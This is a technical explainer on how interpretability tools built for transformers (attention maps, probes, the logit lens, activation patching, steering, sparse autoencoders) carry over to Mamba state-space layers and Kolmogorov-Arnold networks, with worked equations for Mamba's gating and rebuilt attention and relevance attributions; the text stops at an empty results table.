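# Interpreting Mamba, Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Transformers: How Architecture Changes Affect Interpretability

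## Transformers, the tools built for them, and the two changes compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network at each step between input and output, and try to describe those steps in terms a person can follow. Behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Most current interpretability methods were developed on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models.

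Two departures from the transformer design are useful for testing how general the methods are. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, replaces attention, the transformer's way of moving information between words, with a fixed-size memory that it carries through the text. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) replace the fixed nonlinear function of an ordinary neural network with a separate learned one-dimensional function for every connection. Some interpretability methods depend on the parts that these designs remove, while others don't use those parts at all.

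### The transformer block

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at position $i$ after layer $l$, written $h_i^l$, is the residual stream.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that appeared in November, break a layer into two additions. With the token positions written out, they are

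$$\tilde h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(h_1^{\,l-1},\dots,h_i^{\,l-1}\big)$$

$$h_i^{\,l} = \tilde h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\tilde h_i^{\,l}\big)$$

Both lines leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step. Attention takes as input the vectors at every position up to $i$, while the feed-forward layer (MLP) takes only the vector at position $i$. Attention is therefore the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

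An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vectors by learned matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for the tokens concerned. It then computes how much weight position $i$ gives to position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad j \le i$$

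where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum covers the current token and the ones before it, since a model that predicts the next token must not have access to later text. The head takes the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

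The feed-forward layer has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately. It is the same fixed function everywhere, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

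Since layers only add to a token's vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributed to a prediction, and most of the field's tools rely on this.

### The tools and the objects they act on

An attention map plots one head's attention matrix, the weights $A_{ij}$, for one text. It shows which earlier tokens the head drew on. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether this explains the model's output. One reason to doubt it is that, under the attention equations, a head can put a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and that token then adds almost nothing to the head's output.

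A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from an activation (any vector inside the network). High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the vector, but not that later layers use it. High accuracy can also be misleading, so careful studies train the same probe on random labels and check how far the real accuracy exceeds that baseline.

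The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream $h_i^l$ at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that the same projection also works on the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer before it joins the stream. However, middle layers may not store information in the format that $W_U$ decodes. A later version, the tuned lens, first fits a linear map plus an offset for each layer so that the decoded prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one.

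None of these shows cause and effect. Activation patching does. The experimenter runs the model on an input $x$, replaces some internal value $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h_S$, usually taken from a run on an altered input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With $M$ as a measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer, the effect of the replacement is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

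The object can be anything the experimenter can single out and overwrite, such as a head's output, a neuron, or the residual stream at one position.

Steering also intervenes, but with the aim of changing behaviour. The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, define as follows. Collect examples that show a behaviour $z$ and examples that show its opposite, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract:

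$$v_l = \mathbb{E}[h_l \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_l \mid \neg z]$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v_l$ to the residual stream while the model runs pushes its answers towards the behaviour, and adding a negative multiple pushes them away from it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that a single neuron often activates for several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap. An SAE is a second network trained to approximate an activation vector $h$, often from the residual stream, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \phi_k$, with most of the $\alpha_k$ equal to zero. Each direction $\phi_k$ is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features researchers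 extract this way may play no causal role in the model.

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The textbook example comes from a small transformer with only attention layers. The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" the model has to produce "urs". A head in an early layer records in the residual stream at "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in a later layer matches that record, attends to "urs" and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Researchers usually establish a circuit by patching many components and connections and keeping those that affect the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

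### Mamba and KANs replace different terms

Mamba replaces the $\mathrm{Attn}$ term. A Mamba layer maintains a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates once per token, instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one. Information travels between tokens only through that state. The layer still adds its output to the residual stream, as an attention layer does. But it does not compute the matrix $A_{ij}$, so researchers must derive equivalent weights from the recurrence before they can plot an attention map. The state has no exact counterpart in a transformer. The closest is the store of keys and values, which grows with the text and keeps a separate entry for each earlier token, whereas a Mamba state blends the tokens together.

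A KAN changes the computation inside the $\mathrm{MLP}$ term. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, each connection between two units is a single number, and every unit applies the same fixed nonlinearity $\sigma$. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned curve, called the edge function, with one input and one output, and each unit adds up the values it receives. Replacing a transformer's feed-forward layers with KAN layers changes only how the model transforms each token's vector after the tokens exchange information. The model still has attention heads, attention maps and a residual stream, and its tokens exchange information in the same way.

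It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Mamba or a KAN is the more interpretable alternative to the transformer, since a single model can contain both. Mamba makes it hard to trace where a piece of information came from once the state has mixed it with everything else, while KANs are meant to let a person read what a layer computes from its edge functions. Mamba's appeal is that it processes long texts efficiently, and any gain or loss in interpretability is a side effect. Readability is a large part of the case for KANs, whose proponents cite small networks from which they recovered known physical equations.

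### What it takes for a method to transfer

An interpretability method may work unchanged on a new architecture. The tuned lens might work on Mamba, since Paulo and colleagues point out that it depends only on layers that normalise their input and add their output to a running vector, and Mamba's layers do both.

In other cases researchers keep the procedure but apply it to a different object. The steering formula above is a difference of two averages, which need not be averages of the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference on the recurrent state and added it there, a variant they call state steering.

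Sometimes neither is enough, and interpretation has to start from an object that transformers don't have. An edge function in a Kolmogorov-Arnold Network, for example, is a curve that researchers interpret by plotting it or fitting a formula to it. None of the tools listed above does this.

It is easy to make these grades too generous, because most of the tools are arithmetic on vectors and return an answer for any network whose vectors have the right shape, including an untrained one. Barez and colleagues collect several warnings about this. Some methods that highlight the influential parts of an input were insensitive to the model's parameters. A 2025 result on causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simple causal model, showed that a sufficiently complex matching function can fit even a randomly initialised network to the causal model of interest. A steering vector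 that has stopped working also raises no error and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

Running without error is therefore the weakest evidence that a method transfers. It is better evidence if the method fails on a baseline where it should fail, such as random labels or a random network. Interventions provide stronger evidence still, because if a reading of the model's internals is right, changing the value in question should change the output as the reading predicts. A comparison between architectures also needs models that are otherwise similar. For their steering tests, Paulo and colleagues paired a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same dataset, so that a difference in the results would more likely reflect the architecture than the training text. Even then, a method can work on both models but have a smaller effect on one.

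### Where the two designs stand in late 2026

Some large released models combine Mamba layers with attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 family is the clearest current example. The smaller model, Lightning, came out on 11 August, according to its model card (NVIDIA, *nemotron 3.5 lightning*, 2026), and the larger, Super, came out on 15 October (NVIDIA, 2026). Lightning has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and Super has 120 billion, with 12 billion active. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a still larger related model from June, which uses the same hybrid design at 550 billion parameters.

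Few of the layers in these models are attention layers. Lightning started from Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2 (the second version of the Mamba design), 23 mixture-of-experts and 6 attention (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). A mixture-of-experts layer is a feed-forward layer divided into many smaller networks, with a router that selects a few of them for each token. Super's predecessor had 88 layers in a similar pattern. NVIDIA's report on it, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), calls the few attention layers "anchors" that let any token interact directly with any earlier one.

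Hybrid models mix attention and Mamba-2 layers to save memory. The keys and values an attention layer stores grow with the conversation, while a Mamba-2 layer's state stays the same size. On a test of long multi-turn sessions, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 1.9 times the throughput of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, a hybrid with more attention layers. It attributes part of the gap to slower memory growth. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an outside assessment from DeepLearning.AI, placed Ultra far ahead of competitors in speed but outside the top tier in ability.

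Hybrids create a gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the models people use. Paulo and colleagues deliberately left a hybrid out of their tests because it contained attention blocks, which was a sensible way to isolate the recurrent design in 2024. In Nemotron, the same fact might travel through a recurrent state, an attention layer or both. Mixture-of-experts layers complicate experiments further. Patching a value in one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the patch's direct effect from the effect of the changed routing. A finding about a pure Mamba model is therefore good evidence about Mamba layers but weaker evidence about Nemotron.

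KANs have no comparable deployment. They take more computation to train than ordinary feed-forward networks, and Barez and colleagues judge that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models. The evidence that they are readable therefore comes mainly from much smaller networks.

The survey is cautious about transfer in general. It reports that researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens, knowledge editing and circuit evaluation to Mamba or to RWKV, another modern recurrent design, "with varying success", and it treats as unsettled what is specific to transformers and what is common to neural networks. That discussion does not mention KANs, which the survey groups with designs meant to be interpretable from the start. Barez and colleagues leave some basic questions open about Mamba and its relatives: how a recurrent state stores and updates information,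 whether it holds concepts in superposition, and how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates.

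## How a Mamba layer stores and forgets information

A Mamba layer's memory has a fixed size, so the layer loses most of the detail of a long text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) treats this as a compression problem, because a recurrent model's performance is limited by how well its state summarises the text so far. Earlier state-space models (SSMs) applied the same update at every token, so they could not keep a name while dropping a filler word. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current token and called this selection.

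### One token through a Mamba-1 block

The letter $h$ is standard for both the residual stream and the recurrent state. Below, $h_t$ is the recurrent state after token $t$, and $r_t$ is the residual-stream vector at that token.

The block normalises $r_t$ to get $u_t$ and multiplies it by two learned matrices:

$$x_t = W_x u_t, \qquad z_t = W_z u_t$$

The vectors $x_t$ and $z_t$ are each twice as long as $r_t$. The entries of $x_t$, called channels, feed into the state, while $z_t$ is not used until the output gate. In a walkthrough of the layer for interpretability researchers, Danielle and Paulo write that the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 5,120 channels, each with its own memory of $N = 16$ numbers.

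The block next applies a short convolution, which works on each channel separately and replaces the current value with a weighted sum of that value and the three before it, plus a constant. In a toy version with three weights, $-1$, $2$ and $3$, and no constant, the inputs 4, 5, 6 give $-4 + 10 + 18 = 24$ at the third position. The block then applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to get $\tilde x_t$. A token can therefore affect the next three tokens through the convolution alone, without going through the recurrent state. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) treats the convolution as the layer's local memory. In the "Dursley" circuit, an early attention head records which token came before, which a convolution could do without attention.

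From $\tilde x_t$ the block computes the three quantities that control the memory:

$$\Delta_{t,e} = \mathrm{softplus}\big((W_\Delta \tilde x_t)_e + b_e\big), \qquad B_t = W_B \tilde x_t, \qquad C_t = W_C \tilde x_t$$

Here $e$ labels the channel, and $\mathrm{softplus}(a) = \log(1 + \exp(a))$ is always positive. The selection gate $\Delta_{t,e}$ is a step size, with a separate value for each channel. $B_t$ and $C_t$ each have $N$ numbers, which all channels share. $B_t$ sets how strongly the token writes to each of the $N$ slots in a channel's memory, and $C_t$ sets how strongly the layer reads from each slot.

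All three depend on every channel of $\tilde x_t$, so each channel has its own memory, but the other channels also affect it. The gates are also less independent than their number suggests, because $W_\Delta$ is a product of two thin matrices. In one of Danielle and Paulo's examples, 2,048 step sizes are computed from only 64 intermediate numbers.

The state update for channel $e$ is

$$h_{t,e} = \exp(\Delta_{t,e} A_e) \odot h_{t-1,e} + \Delta_{t,e}\, B_t\, \tilde x_{t,e}$$

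where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $A_e$ is a list of $N$ numbers that the model learns in training and that don't depend on the text. They are always negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what remains of the old state, and the second is what the current token adds. With $\Delta$ and $B$ given, the state is a plain sum of contributions from the tokens so far, which is what lets researchers rebuild attention-like weights from it.

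Each layer's state in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model has $5{,}120 \times 16 = 81{,}920$ numbers across all channels, however long the text is. A standard attention layer of the same width stores a key and a value for every token, each with 2,560 numbers. A Mamba layer's state is therefore the same size as the keys and values for 16 tokens.

The layer then reads from the state, applies the output gate and adds the result to the residual stream:

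$$y_{t,e} = C_t \cdot h_{t,e} + D_e\, \tilde x_{t,e}, \qquad r_t \leftarrow r_t + W_{\text{out}}\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\big)$$

The learned constant $D_e$ carries part of the current token straight to the output without passing through the state.

The literature calls both $\Delta_t$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$ gates, but of the two, only $\Delta_t$ affects what the state holds. $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$, the output gate, scales what the layer emits at one token. Gu and Dao compared the effects of selectivity and output gating on Selective Copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A Mamba block with an output gate but an older, non-selective SSM inside scored 56.4%. A selective SSM without the output gate scored 97.0%, and the full Mamba block scored 99.8%.

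### Why a large Δ both writes and forgets

$\Delta_t$ appears in both the decay and the write because SSMs come from control theory, where the state changes continuously in time according to $h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)$. Tokens have no duration of their own, so the model assigns each token $t$ a length of time $\Delta_t$ for which it acts on the state. When $\Delta_t$ is larger, the old contents decay further and the new input accumulates for longer.

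An example with one channel and one slot shows the size of the effect. Take $A = -1$ and $B = C = 1$, leave out the $D$ term, and start from an empty state. The inputs are 2, 1, 1 and the step sizes are 1, 0.1, 0.1:

$$h_1 = 1 \times 2 = 2.000$$

$$h_2 = e^{-0.1} \times 2.000 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.910$$

$$h_3 = e^{-0.1} \times 1.910 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.828$$

About 90% of the final state still comes from the first token. Now raise the last step size to 2:

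$$h_3 = e^{-2} \times 1.910 + 2 \times 1 = 2.258$$

The state is larger than before, but only 0.258 of it comes from the first two tokens. The size of a state is therefore a poor measure of how much it retains from earlier tokens.

Gu and Dao's paper specifies a different rule, zero-order hold, under which the write in this example would be $(1 - e^{-\Delta_t})\,x_t$. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler $\Delta_t x_t$, and they supply the derivation it had lacked. The two rules nearly agree for small steps (0.095 against 0.1 at $\Delta_t = 0.1$) but diverge for large ones (0.865 against 2 at $\Delta_t = 2$). States reconstructed from the paper's formula will therefore differ from those the released code computes.

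The difference also affects how to think of the gate. Under zero-order hold, Gu and Dao prove that the one-slot case reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the classic gate of older recurrent networks, and it makes the state a weighted average of old and new. In the released code the two weights need not add up to one. A step size of 2 keeps 13.5% of the old state and writes the new input at double strength.

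A token can write a lot to the state while erasing little of it, because $B_t$ and $\tilde x_t$ scale the write but not the decay. If the third token in the example had $\Delta_t = 0.1$ and $B_t = 10$, it would add 1.0 to the state and keep 90% of the old contents. A researcher who looks only at $\Delta_t$ can therefore underestimate how much a token wrote.

The forgetting rate also varies within a channel, because each slot has its own entry in $A_e$. Gu and Dao initialize these entries to $-1, -2, \dots, -N$ and set the bias so that initial step sizes are roughly between 0.001 and 0.1. For $N = 16$, these settings give half-lives from less than one token to about 700 tokens.

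When the step size is near zero, the layer skips a filler such as "um" and leaves the state almost unchanged. A very large step size clears the state, which is useful where one document ends and an unrelated one begins. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer model to recall what followed an earlier token, using 256-token sequences. It still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. This is strong evidence that the update can preserve information over long distances, but the task had a vocabulary of only 16 tokens and required the model to remember very little.

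### Mamba-2: shared gates and a formal link to attention

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, grouped the channels into heads of typically 64 or 128. All channels in a head share one $\Delta_t$, and $A$ shrinks to a single number per head. If $P$ is the number of channels in a head, its state is an $N \times P$ table:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, B_t\, \tilde x_t^\top, \qquad a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

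The whole table now decays at one rate, whereas Mamba-1 had a separate rate for every slot of every channel. The single rate limits how precisely an experiment on the gate can locate a mechanism.

The reason for the change was speed. The simpler decay lets graphics processors compute the layer with matrix multiplication, which they are built for, and this makes much larger states practical. Each Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Super has 128 heads of 64 channels with $N = 128$, so its state holds about a million numbers.

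In a GoombaLab blog post, Mamba-2's designers argued that sharing the gate should do little harm, since if one channel should ignore a word, the others probably should too, but they said the question was still open. Lahoti and colleagues, however, write that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power and performs worse than Mamba-1 when the two are equally efficient at inference.

The simpler decay also gives an exact correspondence with a form of attention. Apart from the $D$ term, a head's output at token $i$ is

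$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} (a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1})\,(C_i \cdot B_j)\,\Delta_j \tilde x_j$$

$C_i$ acts as the query, $B_j$ as the key and $\tilde x_j$ as the value. Without a softmax, the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. The product of decays reduces a token's weight according to all the tokens that came after it. Dao and Gu compare this to a positional encoding that depends on the text.

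The correspondence between Mamba-2 and attention is looser for heads. Each head in standard attention has its own queries and keys, but in Mamba-2 many or all heads share the same $B$ and $C$, so they have the same match score $C_i \cdot B_j$ between two tokens. These heads differ in how fast they forget and in the values they carry.

Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ directly from $u_t$, alongside $x_t$. Replacing $\tilde x_t$ with its value from another run therefore changes the content that the layer writes without changing the gate. In Mamba-1, the same replacement changes both, which makes their effects harder to separate.

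### Mamba-3: rotation, a second write and several inputs

A decay factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a number but never reverse its sign. A state updated this way cannot track some simple properties of its input, such as parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s). Rotating the state by 180 degrees at each 1 would track parity, because each rotation reverses the state's sign.

Lahoti and colleagues made this possible by letting the state take complex values, which is equivalent to rotating pairs of state entries by an angle computed from the current token. Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity, compared with 2.3 for Mamba-3 without the rotation and 0.9 for Mamba-2, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

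In practice, the code gets the same output by leaving the state unrotated and rotating $B_t$ and $C_t$ by the angle accumulated so far. The same content can then be stored in different coordinates at different points in a text. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) had to express Mamba-3's state in the current token's frame before averaging over positions.

With the rotation left out, the update that Lahoti and colleagues derive is equivalent to

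$$h_t = \lambda_t \Delta_t\, B_t x_t + e^{\Delta_t A_t}\big(h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\, B_{t-1} x_{t-1}\big)$$

The model computes $\lambda_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. When $\lambda_t = 1$, the update reduces to the Mamba-2 rule. When $\lambda_t$ is smaller, each token enters the state once at its own step and again at the next step, where the next token determines how much of it is added.

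This built-in mixing of neighbours, together with learned constants added to $B$ and $C$, made the short convolution unnecessary. In a 440-million-parameter model, putting the convolution back raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.72 to 15.85.

An optional multi-input version uses processor capacity that would otherwise sit idle during text generation. A Mamba model generating text performs about 2.5 arithmetic operations for each byte it moves, while an H100 processor can sustain about 295 in matrix multiplication. The multi-input version writes several combinations of $B$ and $x$ per token, four in the experiments, without enlarging the state. Average accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters rose from 56.4% to 57.6%. In Mamba-2, each token adds a table to a head's state that is the product of one pattern over slots and one pattern over channels. The multi-input version adds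 a sum of four such products, so there is more to disentangle in each write.

### What an investigator can read or alter

Interventions on a Mamba layer differ in how far their effects spread. Some alter the state, which affects every later token in the same layer. Others change only the current token's output, so they reach later tokens only through the layers above.

| Object | Affects later tokens in the same layer? | Nearest transformer counterpart |
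|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block, $r_t$ | Yes | The same object |
| Convolution output, $\tilde x_t$ (Mamba-1 and -2) | Yes | Value vector, already mixed with its neighbours |
| Selection gate, $\Delta_t$ | Yes | None exact; its decay works like a text-dependent positional encoding |
| Write vector, $B_t$ | Yes | Key |
| Read vector, $C_t$ | No | Query |
| Recurrent state, $h_t$ | Yes | Store of keys and values, with the tokens blended |
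| Readout, $y_t$ | No | A head's weighted average of values |
| Output gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$ | No | Multiplying branch of a gated feed-forward layer |
| Block output | No | Output of an attention or feed-forward layer |

Researchers have already used several of these. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) trained probes on the states and gates of two Mamba-2 models, and also replaced and rescaled the gates. Wang and Reid read and edited both the residual stream and the state. They found that it can matter whether they read the state before or after the current token's write. In a typo-correction task, the token where they read the state was also the one writing the correction.

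Setting $\Delta_t$ to zero is the closest equivalent to blocking attention to a token. The decay factor becomes 1 and the write becomes 0, so the state passes through unchanged. However, the token can still affect its neighbours through the convolution, and in Mamba-3 the next token's update also writes part of the blocked token to the state.

A Mamba layer stores no attention matrix of the kind found in transformers. Mamba-2's fast training algorithm computes small blocks of the equivalent attention weights for stretches of text, but only as an intermediate step, and generation does not use them.

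The basic Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 designs also have no separate feed-forward layer. Gu and Dao merged its function into the Mamba block. Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one attention layer plus its feed-forward layer, so the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 64 blocks, while a Pythia transformer of the same size has 32. Researchers can switch off a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers separately to see whether a behaviour depends on moving information or transforming it, but a Mamba block uses the same projections for both. Some models with Mamba layers do have separate feed-forward layers. Mamba-3 alternates its blocks with ordinary feed-forward layers, as GoombaLab's *Mamba-3 Part 1* explains, and Nemotron has mixture-of-experts layers.

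A Mamba layer also has no per-token cache. In a transformer, an experimenter can overwrite the key and value of the fifth token long after the model has processed it. In Mamba, that token's contribution is by then part of a sum, so the direct way to change it is to intervene when the layer writes it and then rerun the model on the rest of the text.

The lack of a cache also lowers performance. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same data and tested them on FDA, a benchmark for extracting information from loosely structured documents. The transformer scored 58.4, Mamba-2 23.7 and the standard Mamba-3 23.4. On TQA, a question-answering test, the gap was only about three points.

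## Attention maps and input attributions rebuilt for Mamba

For given gate values, a Mamba layer's state is a sum of contributions from the tokens so far, so each token has a weight in the layer's output. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives these weights and calls them hidden attention. Later methods give every input token or pixel a score, called an attribution, for its part in a prediction. They differ mainly in how much of the Mamba block they take into account.

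### Unrolling the recurrence

The weighted sum given earlier for a Mamba-2 head has a counterpart for each Mamba-1 channel. Starting from an empty state, the first token makes the state $\Delta_1 B_1 \tilde x_1$. The second turns it into $\exp(\Delta_2 A) \odot \Delta_1 B_1 \tilde x_1 + \Delta_2 B_2 \tilde x_2$, and so on. Reading the state with $C_i$, and again leaving out the $D$ term, gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \cdot \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \exp(\Delta_k A) \odot \Delta_j B_j\Big)$$

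The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how strongly the layer writes token $j$ to the state, how much of it remains after the tokens in between, and how strongly the layer reads it at token $i$.

In the three-token example from the previous section, $A = -1$, $B = C = 1$, and the step sizes are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights on the last output are

$$\alpha_{31} = e^{-0.2} \times 1 = 0.819, \qquad \alpha_{32} = e^{-0.1} \times 0.1 = 0.090, \qquad \alpha_{33} = 0.100$$

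With the inputs 2, 1 and 1, these weights reproduce the output of 1.828. If the last step size is 2, the weights become 0.122, 0.014 and 2.000.

As in Mamba-2, the weights don't have to sum to one. These two sets sum to 1.009 and 2.136. Reversing the sign of $C_3$ would make all three weights negative.

Each channel also has its own matrix of weights. Ali and colleagues divide these further, counting one matrix for each of the $N$ memory slots in a channel. The smallest Vision Mamba, an image classifier built from Mamba layers, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable vision transformer has 3 attention heads. With 16 slots per channel, the Mamba layer has about 2,000 times as many matrices. All channels share $B$ and $C$ and differ only in $A$ and $\Delta$, so the matrices are less varied than their number suggests.

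There are too many matrices to inspect individually, so researchers average them over channels. Averaging can hide how much individual channels use a token. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and $-0.5$ in another, the average is zero, although both channels use the token.

Ali and colleagues plotted the weights of a 130-million-parameter Mamba beside those of a Pythia transformer of similar size and found them alike, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) reports a similar resemblance for a larger Mamba and for two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. The resemblance is weak evidence because both papers took absolute values of the recurrent models' weights and rescaled them before plotting. This removes the weights' signs and totals, two of the main differences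 from softmax attention.

### What the map leaves out

Hidden attention covers only the step from $\tilde x$ to $y$. The convolution comes before this step, so $\tilde x_j$ already contains information from the three tokens before $j$, and a large weight on position $j$ may be due to one of them. The output gate is applied afterward, so a large weight adds almost nothing to the residual stream in channels where the gate is close to zero. The map also doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

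Ali and colleagues adapted two transformer methods to fill part of this gap. The first, attention rollout, averages the matrices in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. The second, Mamba-Attribution, also multiplies each layer's averaged matrix by a gradient taken after the output gate. This gradient measures how sensitive a chosen class's score is to the block's output, so the attribution depends on both the gate and the class.

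They tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out pixels in order of relevance and recording the average accuracy. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. They also measured how well each map separated the object from its background. Each cell gives Vision Mamba first and the vision transformer second, in percent.

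| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Object separation, pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 67.6 / 59.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 71.0 / 66.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attribution | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 74.7 / 79.3 |

Vision Mamba usually loses accuracy faster than the transformer, whichever pixels are blacked out first. Ali and colleagues suspect that it is more sensitive to black patches, and they warn against using the numbers to rank the architectures. On object separation, which doesn't involve blacking out pixels, Mamba's raw and rollout maps are better than the transformer's, but its gradient-weighted maps are worse. On film reviews, Mamba-Attribution did about as well as the corresponding method on BERT, an older transformer.

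### MambaLRP: passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score for a class and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens or pixels. Its central requirement, conservation, is that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) looked for where Mamba violates this requirement.

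They began with the simplest form of LRP, gradient × input, which assigns a value $x$ the relevance $x\,\partial f/\partial x$, where $f$ is the class score. This conserves relevance through any linear step $y = wx$, because $x\,\partial f/\partial x = xw\,\partial f/\partial y = y\,\partial f/\partial y$. Conservation fails at three places in a Mamba block.

**SiLU.** This function is $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Since $\sigma(x)$ also changes with $x$, the gradient has an extra term:

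$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} + x^2\sigma'(x)\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

At $x = 2$, with $\partial f/\partial y = 1$, a relevance of 1.76 at the output becomes 2.18 at the input. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which removes the extra term.

In a selective SSM, the current token contributes $\Delta_t\,(C_t \cdot B_t)\,\tilde x_t$ to its own output. $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of the token, so even with $\Delta_t$ fixed, this contribution is a product of three factors that scale with the token, and gradient × input counts it three times. MambaLRP holds the decay, write and read factors constant, as if the layer were an older, non-selective SSM with those values.

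At the **output gate**, the block multiplies the readout by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$. Both factors depend on the block's input, and each receives the full relevance, so the total doubles. MambaLRP avoids this by giving half to each branch. Treating the gate as a constant and sending all the relevance through the SSM branch did worse in the test described below, scoring 3.592 on ImageNet against MambaLRP's 4.715.

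In code, implementing the repairs means blocking the gradient at certain points and then computing gradient × input as usual. Each explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. On Mamba-130M without optimised kernels, this took 0.43 seconds, compared with 22.8 seconds for integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

For their main test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs from least to most relevant and then in the reverse order, tracking the class logit each time. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. SST-2 is a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative.

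| Method | Vision Mamba, ImageNet | Mamba-2.8B, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
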